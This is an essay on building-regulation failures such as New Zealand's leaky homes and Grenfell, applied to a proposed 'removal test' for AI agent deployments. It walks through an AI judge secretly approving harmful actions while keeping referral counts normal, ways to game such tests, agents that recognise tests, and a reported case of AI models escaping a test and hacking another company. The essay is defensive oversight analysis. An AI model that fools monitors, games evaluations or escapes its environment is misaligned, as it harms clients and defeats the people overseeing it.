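New Zealand made a similar change with its Building Act 1991, which replaced prescriptive rules with a performance-based code from January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted to encourage innovation and efficiency. Builders could follow official "acceptable solutions", which served the same purpose as "deemed to satisfy" codes. They could also propose "alternative solutions" with evidence that these met the code. Private certifiers could compete with local councils to approve buildings.

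Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand from the mid-1990s. They had no eaves, and their outer walls were a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene. Many had no cavity behind the skin to let water drain away, and many built after 1995 had untreated timber frames. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drove rain into cracks and joints, where it was trapped and rotted the frames.

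Estimates of the damage vary widely. Layton considers PricewaterhouseCoopers' 2009 report for the government the most thorough. It estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings were affected, with a consensus forecast of 42,000 at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, also cites an estimate of NZ$23 billion for 89,000 buildings. Both totals work out at roughly NZ$260,000 to NZ$270,000 a building, so they differ mainly because they assume different numbers of leaky buildings.

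The journalist Peter Dyer put the cost much higher, at NZ$47 billion. He relied on a report that the government had never released, according to 1News' *Rottenomics author says leaky buildings saga has cost New Zealand $47 billion* (2019). RNZ's *Expert* (2019) notes that his figure covers only dwellings, not schools or hospitals.

The problem has also persisted. Mosley describes a complex of 61 Auckland townhouses, built in about 2000, where serious defects came to light in 2024. The price of a unit fell from NZ$850,000 to about NZ$420,000, a loss of some NZ$26 million across the complex. The owners had no legal remedy, because New Zealand law bars claims over building work more than ten years old. Mosley argues that this limit gives firms a reason to make cladding that lasts ten years, although the structure behind it should last much longer.

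### Rival explanations for the leaks

The system that replaced the performance-based code in 2004 was more conservative but still performance-based. Many people nevertheless blame the original code itself, and Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) states that the regime "demonstrably failed".

May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, thinks that New Zealand houses would have leaked under the old rules too, but that officials would probably have dealt with the leaks before they became a crisis. He points to Vancouver, where buildings under a more prescriptive code had similar leaks. The authorities there suspended the use of that type of cladding until Canada updated its code. In New Zealand, signs of the problem appeared in the mid-1990s, but it became a national scandal only in 2002.

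May blames the way the government ran its system. The code gave little detail on external moisture, and the national authority had approved no methods for keeping it out. Neither the councils nor the private certifiers could judge how the new claddings would perform, and many certifiers had little training. The Act did not require inspections during construction. May describes a "race to the bottom" in which developers could build where the council was lenient, then choose whether the council or a private certifier would approve the work.

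Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) offer another explanation in *Weathertight buildings*. A conventional house had several defences against damp. The building industry adopted the Mediterranean style and untreated timber at different times and for different reasons, and each change removed one of those defences. Few people expected the combination to fail, and even those who warned about individual changes did not fully see how a faulty component could ruin a whole building.

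A removal test might have revealed this danger. An assessor would have assumed that water had got behind the cladding and asked what would protect the frame. A cavity would have drained much of the water, and treated timber would have resisted rot for longer. Without either, the cladding was the only protection. The assessor would have had to repeat the test whenever one of the defences changed, because a design that passed with treated timber in 1994 might have failed with untreated timber in 1996.

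A columnist in the trade magazine Building Today denies that the code was at fault, writing that "not one leaky building complied" with it. In his view, the real code was its list of performance statements, and the acceptable solutions were only for simple buildings, but designers and officials came to follow them like a cookbook. He also says no version of the code before 2004 included the type of sealed cladding that trapped water.

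He may be right, but this doesn't explain why officials approved so many of the buildings. If a code tells builders to keep water out, nearly every leaky house breaks it. That didn't help buyers, who discovered the breach only when the frame had rotted. The column is more convincing as evidence that New Zealand's main problem was how it checked buildings, rather than the goal it had set.

Layton questions whether the reform did more harm than good. He starts with the NZ$11.3 billion estimate and converts it to 1991 prices, which halves it to NZ$5.6 billion. He then discounts the repairs at 8% a year, because later costs count for less, and gets NZ$1.9 billion. Following May, he subtracts 23% for leaks he assumes would have happened anyway. He also removes sales tax and adds an allowance for other buildings, which brings the cost to about NZ$1.4 billion. New Zealand built NZ$77.4 billion worth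 of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so he concludes that the reform could have paid for itself if it raised productivity by about 1.8%.

This threshold seems too low. Layton discounts the cost of the repairs but apparently not the value of the new buildings. If he had discounted both, and construction was spread evenly over those years, the threshold would be about 3.3%. He also leaves out the damage to people's health, which he says is hard to quantify, and a higher estimate of repair costs would raise the threshold further. His calculation shows that the reform might have been worthwhile, but he doesn't measure how much productivity improved. Layton says New Zealand would have been much better off with the innovation and without the leaks.

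New Zealand is again considering fewer outside checks on building work. *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem*, from Auckland University of Technology, describes a scheme that would remove some checks for firms that meet strict criteria, though the government would still audit them. The piece warns that builders' defects might go unnoticed.

### Weak checks and gamed tests

May calls accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation. Firms gain flexibility in exchange for responsibility for the outcome, which may be expensive or impossible to observe. An inspector enforcing a prescriptive rule can at least check something visible, though it may not be what matters most.

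Officials might also avoid stating the outcome precisely. May cites a survey of people who helped write American building codes, in which only 20% felt comfortable giving a number for acceptable loss of life. When the goal is left vague, the experts who analyse each building decide in practice how safe it must be.

Management-based rules have a similar problem. When American meat inspectors began checking companies' safety plans as well as the meat, many lacked the training in microbiology to judge the plans. May describes a ConAgra plant that had repeated problems from January 2001. Inspectors failed to act, and in the summer of 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat after an outbreak of E. coli.

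Building collapses are even harder to regulate by results because they are rare. A regulator can measure the smoke from a chimney continuously but has to rely on a prediction of how a building would behave after losing a column. Coglianese and colleagues report one workshop participant's fear that such predictions lead to "legitimate self-delusion". A firm can interpret its models and data in favour of its own design without intending to deceive anyone. An AI developer that ran its own removal test could show the same bias when choosing the test cases.

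Prescriptive rules can hide uncertainty too. Workshop participants called them a possible "fig leaf" because perhaps nobody knows how much safety they provide. For example, the 34-kilopascal load for key elements looks exact but came from a single explosion.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor who contributed to both studies, describes further dangers in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). The most serious is fraud. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with cars that ran cleanly in official tests but polluted far more on the road. Firms can also legally do just enough to pass a test, which Coglianese compares to "teaching to the test" in schools. An AI service might pass a test it should fail, without the company's knowledge, if its agents recognised the test.

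He also warns of tunnel vision, in which a rule protects one value at the expense of others. American regulators required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults could not open them easily either, and some left the caps off, which put children at greater risk. The first tests for car airbags used only dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. A rule for AI services that limited only harmful actions would have the same fault, since a company could comply by blocking nearly everything.

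These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing performance-based rules with other kinds and found none. In 2017 Coglianese still described the supposed superiority of performance standards as largely theoretical. The case against them also lacks systematic evidence and rests mainly on individual failures.

### Grenfell Tower

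England's combination of broad duties and detailed guidance failed at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London. On 14 June 2017 a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the tower in thin aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

The regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". The public inquiry led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick found in its first report in 2019 that the walls had not done so and had actively helped the fire to spread. The requirement was therefore sound, but the building did not comply with it, and the people who should have noticed the breach did not, as in New Zealand.

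The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, describes how the guidance contributed. Approved Document B, the fire safety guidance, accepted a British fire rating called Class 0 for the outer surface of tall buildings. A product earned this rating in small-scale tests that focused on its surface. The tests did not show how a complete wall would burn, and a panel with a metal face could pass despite having plastic inside. The inquiry concluded that Class 0 was unsuitable for judging such panels.

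By law, following the guidance helps to show that a building complies but does not prove it. But the inquiry found that many people in the industry treated the guidance as a definitive statement of what the law required. The government also had reason to doubt Class 0, because panels with this type of core burned violently in a large test it commissioned in 2001. The government kept the results confidential and left the rating in the guidance.

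The guidance also allowed compliance through a large-scale test of a whole wall, which was closer to a true performance standard. But the inquiry found that Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, had manipulated this test in 2014 by adding fire-resistant boards to help the wall pass. The test report did not mention the boards.

Grenfell therefore doesn't settle the argument between prescription and performance, because the prescriptive rules included a bad standard, a manufacturer gamed the performance test, and nobody enforced the broad duty above them. Grenfell is particularly hard to reconcile with the engineers' position of 1970, which relied on up-to-date codes and professional responsibility. The inquiry criticised the architect, the fire engineers, the contractors and the council's building control department, and found that firms on the project had tended to assume that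 fire safety was someone else's job.

Guidance can cause a common-cause failure. The designer, contractor and inspector look like three separate safeguards, but if they all rely on the same document, an error in it can defeat all three. A useful removal test would be to assume the guidance is wrong and work out who would notice.

The government responded with both kinds of rule. A review it commissioned from the engineer Judith Hackitt recommended in 2018 that regulation focus on outcomes and make clear who was responsible for them. Later that year the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats above 18 metres. The ban gives designers less freedom, but it applies however a fire starts, and inspectors can enforce it without predicting how the fire would behave.

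The inquiry recommended revising the guidance and adding a warning to every section that following it will not necessarily satisfy the law. The government accepted this in February 2025, having already asked the Building Safety Regulator for a fundamental review of the guidance as a whole. In March 2025 Approved Document B stopped accepting the old British ratings for how materials react to fire, including Class 0. The warning should help, but a small firm would still need a way to find out whether the guidance is adequate for its building. Albu's proposal of simple rules with large margins would serve such a firm better.

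### When each form works

Coglianese and Lazer suggest that a regulator choosing between prescriptive and performance-based rules ask whether it can measure results accurately at a reasonable cost, and whether firms have similar operations and use technology that changes slowly.

| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator can measure results cheaply** | Prescriptive or performance-based | Performance-based |
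| **The regulator can't measure results cheaply** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

They offer this as a general guide, other things being equal. It also assumes that somebody can make each form work. A management-based rule is useful only if firms consider the public's interests when they plan, and then carry out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not require them to follow the plan.

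Competence also matters because a performance-based rule gives designers more decisions to make. New Zealand gave builders that freedom without ensuring that they knew how to use it, and Mosley notes that the government had also dropped its apprentice training scheme. Checking has to be independent in practice, which it isn't if a developer can shop around for a lenient certifier. The inspector also needs enough expertise to reject a bad calculation.

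All three forms depend on a regulator that learns, because each goes out of date in its own way. Zuccollo and Hensen point out that prescriptive rules fail when their assumptions prove wrong or incomplete. The Christchurch earthquake, for example, showed how poorly people had understood the ground beneath houses that complied with the code. Performance-based rules fail when testing can't keep up with new products, or when problems take years to appear. Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley's *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation* (2013) adds that New Zealand's local authorities each administered the rules separately, with weak channels for feedback.

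Mumford has proposed treating new regulation as an experiment. A regulator might allow 1,000 houses of a new design and see how they perform before allowing more. Zuccollo and Hensen like the principle but think it probably wouldn't work for houses, because leaks can take so long to appear. This approach might suit AI services better, since many of their failures show up within days or weeks. A short trial could still miss a rare failure, and the service might change before the trial ended.

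A regulator can also combine the forms. Coglianese and colleagues describe prescriptive rules with an "equivalency clause", which lets a firm use another method if it can show that the method performs as well. Firms that lack the expertise to design their own solution can still follow the prescribed one. American railway regulators apply both forms at once, requiring passenger trains to have sections that absorb crash energy and specifying how much energy the trains must absorb in tests.

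### From principles to rules for AI

The same choice arose when governments began to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed starting with broad principles, such as requiring systems to be safe and secure, and making the requirements more specific over time. They argued that specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but can soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They accepted that a few requirements could be specific from the start. They also wanted regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers applied the principles, and governments to build expertise urgently.

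The proposal depended on seven assumptions. Three were about the technology: its risks were changing quickly and poorly understood, many safety practices were new, and developers were best placed to improve them. The other four were that developers' interests differed from the public's, that regulators lacked expertise and information, that regulators could still judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules, and that developers could cope with uncertainty about what the law required. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that anyone who rejected these assumptions might prefer more rules.

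New Zealand's experience casts doubt on the assumption that regulators can judge practices before they can write good rules. Its councils and certifiers could neither judge the new claddings nor write good rules for them. A country that adopted the principles first and left the oversight and expertise for later would repeat much of what New Zealand did in 1991. The proposal therefore depends on its second and third recommendations, which cost governments more than the first.

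In a 2025 article, *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum argued that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed, prescriptive rules. They preferred management-based regulation, which requires firms to manage their own risks under a regulator's supervision. This agrees with the table above, since AI services differ greatly and many of their harms are hard to measure. But it would also leave firms to judge their own safety, which is where they are most likely to delude themselves.

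The best type of rule may differ between parts of the same service. A regulator could set a firm limit on how many clients' accounts one agent can reach, because that number is visible in the agent's permissions. Nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe as directly, so at first a regulator may only be able to enforce a duty to analyse and plan for one. A removal test could reasonably be one of the early specific requirements, because it limits the damage without dictating which safeguards a company must use. Someone other than the company would need to choose at least some of the test cases.

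## Writing and verifying a requirement for an AI deployment

A regulator that wanted AI services to survive the loss of a safeguard could combine all three forms of rule in one short text. The example below is not existing law, and a regulator would have to choose its own figures.

### A specimen requirement

1. **Scope.** These rules apply to any service or test in which an AI model can act on other systems. The worst single action that the model's permissions allow sets the grade. In grade 1, staff can undo that action within a day. In grade 2, they can't. In grade 3, it could kill people or shut down an essential service. Grade 1 services need only follow a standard list of safeguards.
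2. **Register.** The operator must list every safeguard and state whether it fails open or closed. The operator must also list everything that two or more safeguards share, such as a model, a supplier or an administrator account.
3. **Removal.** The assessor must remove each safeguard in turn, whatever might cause its loss. The assessor first switches it off, then restores it and makes it give the most harmful output its permissions allow. In grade 3, the assessor must also remove every pair.
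4. **Damage limit.** The standard load is one harmful attempt in every 1,000 actions, each against a different client. Under that load, no removal may lead to harm to more than ten clients, or 15% of clients if that is fewer, before the operator contains the fault. In a test environment, and for the worst actions in grade 3, the limit is zero. With every safeguard working, the service may block no more than 2% of harmless actions.
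5. **Key elements.** If the service can't meet the limit without a particular safeguard, the operator must explain why no substitute is practical. That safeguard must then withstand ten days of attack by four specialists from each of three starting points. It must also withstand any single change that one administrator can make.
6. **Common causes.** The assessor must repeat the removal test for each shared item, removing everything that depends on it at once. With every safeguard working, the service may let through no more than 6% of harmful test actions.
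7. **Retesting.** The operator must repeat the affected tests before changing a model, prompt, permission or supplier, and within a week of finding that a supplier has changed a model without notice.

### The form of each clause

The scope clause is prescriptive because a company that chose its own grade would have a reason to choose a low one, and because an inspector can read an agent's permissions directly. The clause covers tests as well as public services because the Anthropic incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

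A management-based rule suits the register because only the operator knows how the service fits together. Such rules often depend on a list of hazards, but this one starts from the parts of the service. At a minimum, it requires the operator to list shared items, because a hurried analysis could easily leave them out.

The removal and damage clauses together make a tight performance-based rule. They specify the test and the acceptable result, and the company can use any safeguards that achieve that result. The standard load of one attempt in 1,000 has no better basis than 5 pounds per square inch had in 1970, so the regulator should publish where the figure came from and set a date for replacing it.

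For key elements, the specimen requirement combines a management-based duty to explain with a performance test under a stated attack. A list of approved designs would be easier to inspect, but advances in attackers' tools would soon make it outdated.

The operator has to do analysis to find common causes, so that duty is also management-based. The 6% limit is a performance-based check on the analysis. A high joint miss rate may reveal a weakness that two safeguards share, even if nobody listed it.

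A prescriptive rule suits retesting because an inspector can compare the dates of changes with the dates of tests without judging anyone's reasoning.

### Applying it to the agent platform

The invented office platform falls into grade 2, because its agents send emails and make payments that staff can't reliably undo within a day. With 2,000 clients, the damage limit is ten. The assessor estimates the damage from each removal like this:

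clients harmed = actions before containment × 1/1,000 × share of harmful attempts that take effect

In a test that the deployment passes, the assessor disables the shutdown control in the staging copy and reports a misbehaving agent to the operators. The operators cancel every agent's credentials instead, and the last agent stops after seven minutes. The agents take about 490 actions in that time, so the standard load produces less than one harmful attempt. The judge and the other safeguards still work and let through only 4% of such attempts.

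When the assessor switches off the AI judge, the platform fails closed as intended, so work stops but no client is harmed. The assessor then restores the judge and sets it to approve every harmful action while still referring 5,000 harmless ones to the reviewers, so that the daily totals look normal. Of 1,000 harmful test actions, 400 take effect, and nobody notices the fault for a full day. At 100 harmful attempts a day, such a fault would harm 40 clients in that time. The platform fails the requirement because it would pass the limit of ten after six hours.

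The company redesigns the deployment and starts sending the judge one decoy a minute. If the judge misses four in a row, an alarm goes off after about 280 real actions, and an automatic control then restricts the agents to drafting. The company also examines the 400 actions that took effect and finds that 330 used permissions the agents rarely need, such as adding a new payee. It removes those permissions, which leaves 70 of the 400 actions.

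The assessor must then repeat the test for the human reviewers. The judge can only clear an action or refer it, so if the reviewers approve everything, every harmful action it refers goes ahead. The decoys don't reveal this fault if operators withdraw them before a reviewer reads them. The reviewers have time for only 1,000 more actions a day, too few for all 1,440 daily decoys, so the company sends them one in ten. Four straight misses raise an alarm after about 40 minutes.

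| Design | Safeguard removed | Actions before containment | Harmful attempts that take effect | Clients harmed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shutdown control | 490 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Original | AI judge | 100,000 | 40% | 40 |
| Redesigned | AI judge | 280 | 7% | 0.02 |
| Redesigned | Human reviewers | 2,780 | 7% | 0.2 |

The decoys alone would have been enough to pass, but they detect only the faults that affect them. If an update made the judge miss one kind of harmful payment, the judge might still refer every decoy, and the fault could last for days. With fewer permissions, even a judge that missed every harmful action would allow harm to only seven clients a day. The operators would then have about 34 hours, instead of six, to learn of the fault another way, such as from a client's complaint.

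The smaller permissions also help when a larger share of actions is harmful, for example if an outsider hijacked many agents at once. With decoys alone, the average damage would stay within ten clients until about one action in 11 was harmful. Adding the smaller permissions would raise that threshold to about half of all actions.

The limited credentials and the isolated environment are still key elements, so the specialists have to attack them. The base model is shared, but removing it has the same result as removing the judge, because reviewers never see what the judge clears.

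With every safeguard working, the original platform let 40 of 1,000 harmful actions through. Given the margin of error, the true rate is no more than about 5.4%, which is within the 6% limit. An assessor should compare this upper bound with the limit, because otherwise a company could pass by running a small test and getting lucky.

### What an assessor needs to see

The assessor needs a log of every test action, showing what the agent proposed, what each safeguard decided, and whether and when the action took effect. A certificate marked "passed" is little use to anyone who wants to check the result. With a separate verdict from each safeguard, a second assessor can recount the results under a different definition of a miss.

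The log must also show which version of the model answered each call. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* found that suppliers sometimes substitute another version, and the change can affect how harmless actions are handled as well as harmful ones. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 4 of 379 harmless actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 76. An older set of results that the operator attributed to Sonnet 4.6 contained only six false alarms. The older tests used a different prompt, which may explain the gap, but the records held no version string, so nobody can rule out a different model. An assessor therefore needs the exact prompt as well as the version.

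Some of the test cases have to come from outside the company. Yang's rule layer missed 53% of harmful actions in the outside test set, but only about 6% in each of the two sets its developers had used to improve it. The assessor should report results on outside cases separately, because an overall average would hide a gap that large.

Evidence of detection is the time the assessor introduced each fault and the time the alarm sounded or someone acted. The assessor should choose when to introduce each fault without telling the shift. A record of who responded and what they did next would show whether the alarm led to containment.

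The test also needs checking. After analysing an older set of results, but before collecting new verdicts from the judges, Yang set a limit on how closely the rule layer's misses could match a judge's. He decided to apply the same limit to pairs of AI judges as a control. All four pairs that included the rule layer passed, but so did a pair of judges that clearly failed together, so he concluded that passing proved nothing. An assessor could run a similar control by putting a deliberately bad design, such as two identical judges, through the common-causes test, which is too weak if that design passes.

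The operator could present all this evidence in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case states the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which the arguments hold. Reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Safety cases became common in industries such as energy and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics argued that design rules didn't lead companies to examine the safety of a whole system.

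A removal test would supply only part of the evidence. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the objective that a system have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. Showing that the system survives the loss of a safeguard doesn't establish a probability that low. Buhl and colleagues also report criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and hard to review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

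The choice of assessor matters as much as the documents. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) warns about evaluators who helped design the controls they assess, and about customers who mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but her concerns apply to any removal test that a company pays for. A report on the platform should name the parts the assessor didn't remove.

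### Ways of gaming the test

A company could divide the register into parts that are too small. Suppose the original platform replaced its judge with ten judges, each serving 200 clients but all running on the same model. Removing one judge would harm four clients a day instead of 40, so the platform might pass without being any safer. The common-causes clause prevents this by requiring the assessor to remove all ten together. A company could also leave a part out of the register, such as an emergency credential that opens every account. To find omissions, the assessor should compare the register with the platform's actual accounts and network settings.

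Easy test cases are harder to spot. If a company tested Yang's rule layer on nine cases of the kind it had already learned to handle for every case of a new kind, the overall miss rate would be about 11%, even though the layer missed more than half of the new kind. Test cases can also reveal the answer. Of Yang's 560 harmful actions, 126 had descriptions containing a revealing word, so he hid the descriptions from the judges.

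Discarding disputed cases can also make a test easier. For one test set, an independent reviewer relabelled 224 actions and disagreed with the original label on 31, which the developers then dropped. That is reasonable in research, where a wrong label would distort the measurement, but a company could do the same to remove its hardest cases. The outside assessor can prevent this by supplying at least half the cases, keeping them secret, replacing them after use and scoring disputed ones separately.

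If every referral counted as a catch, a useless judge could pass by referring all 100,000 daily actions, even though the reviewers could read only 6,000 of them. In a less extreme case, Yang added GPT-5.5 to three other judges and it appeared to catch 21 more harmful actions, but eight of those were only referrals. An assessor should mix the referred test actions into the reviewers' normal work and count each one as a catch only if a reviewer stops it. Referrals beyond the reviewers' daily capacity should count as misses.

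A company might also assign extra people to watch the logs on the day of the test. If the contract lets the assessor introduce the fault at any time within a month, the company would have to keep them watching for the whole month.

### Where the clause could fit today

In the United States, the most immediate opportunity is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

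The companies have since agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee. None of the dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish.

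None of these commitments requires a service to survive the loss of a safeguard. The four layers check that controls work, whereas a removal test assumes that one doesn't. An auditor could confirm that every safeguard on the original platform was working and never discover that a faulty judge would lead to 40 clients being harmed each day.

The companies could put a removal test in their minimum standards in January without waiting for legislation. They have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which would let them choose a common load and damage limit. But the accord is voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment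 with very different assessments.

The European Commission has much stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developers of the most capable models must test how well their models resist attack, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, but these duties don't include ensuring that a model stays safe if a safeguard is lost.

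Article 15 of the Act comes closer. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. But it doesn't specify what to remove or how much damage is acceptable, so it resembles England's general duty on building collapse without the fixed limits in the guidance. A technical standard written to support Article 15 could set such limits. For general-purpose models, the voluntary Code of Practice would be a more natural place for them because it includes a process for identifying risks.

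California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is mainly management-based. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. It doesn't require a removal test or set a damage limit. However, a developer that wrote a removal test into its own framework would be legally required to carry it out, which would give the test more force than a promise under the White House accord.

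In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The specimen would apply to such a test because its scope depends on what a model can do, and it would set the limit for harm to outsiders at zero.

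California's 2026 legislative session is over (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), so a new clause would have to wait for a later session. The clause's details could matter beyond the state. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

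### What compliance would cost

**False refusals** are the drawback users would notice first. If the platform's judge flagged harmless actions as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Yang's tests, it would refer about 20,000 a day to reviewers who can handle 6,000. At Sonnet 5's rate it would refer about 1,000, but Sonnet 5 also missed more than four times as many harmful actions. Ordinary office work would give different figures from Yang's cases, but a company would still have to choose between the two kinds of error. Extra safeguards tend to add false refusals, because any one of them can stop a harmless action. Two that each wrongly block 2% could together block as much as 4%, which would exceed the specimen's limit.

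**Delay** comes partly from the redesign. Suppose 600 of the platform's legitimate daily actions needed the permissions that the company removed. Clients' staff would have to do those tasks themselves, which at five minutes each would take 50 hours a day across all clients. Each client would get an average of one extra task about every three days. The decoys would also cause roughly three false alarms a year. If each one paused the agents for half an hour, about 2,100 actions would wait.

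**Duplicated systems** can cost much more than detection. If each check by a judge costs one penny, the existing judge costs about £1,000 a day. A second judge checking every action would double that, while the decoys cost about £14 a day. A removal test doesn't require a company to duplicate every system, and taking away a permission may be the cheapest way to pass. The staging copy adds to the cost, although companies that test their software properly may already have one.

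**The burden on small developers** comes from costs that don't fall when a firm has fewer clients. Attacking the platform's two key elements would take 240 days of specialist work. At £1,000 a day, that is £240,000, or £120 for each of its 2,000 clients. A competitor with the same design and 20 clients would spend £12,000 per client. Desai warns that assurance will leave gaps across the market if smaller firms can't afford it.

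Building codes deal with this by exempting simple buildings, such as ordinary houses, from the removal test. The standard list for grade 1 could work the same way. It might require separate credentials for each client, a spending limit, a log that agents can't alter, and a tested way to stop the agents. An inspector could check all four without a staging copy or a set of harmful test cases.

The comparison fails if the exemption depends on company size, because a small house can hold only a few people, but a firm with three employees could run an agent that orders synthetic DNA. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small firms avoid those duties whatever their systems can do. The specimen instead lets a small firm lower its grade by giving up a permission. For example, an accounting start-up might move from grade 2 to grade 1, and avoid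 most of the cost, if its agents prepared payments but left its clients' staff to release them.

Firms would have a reason to exaggerate what they can undo, just as housebuilders had a reason to leave a strengthened ground floor out of the storey count. An inspector could check a firm's claim by picking a recent action and timing how long staff take to reverse it.
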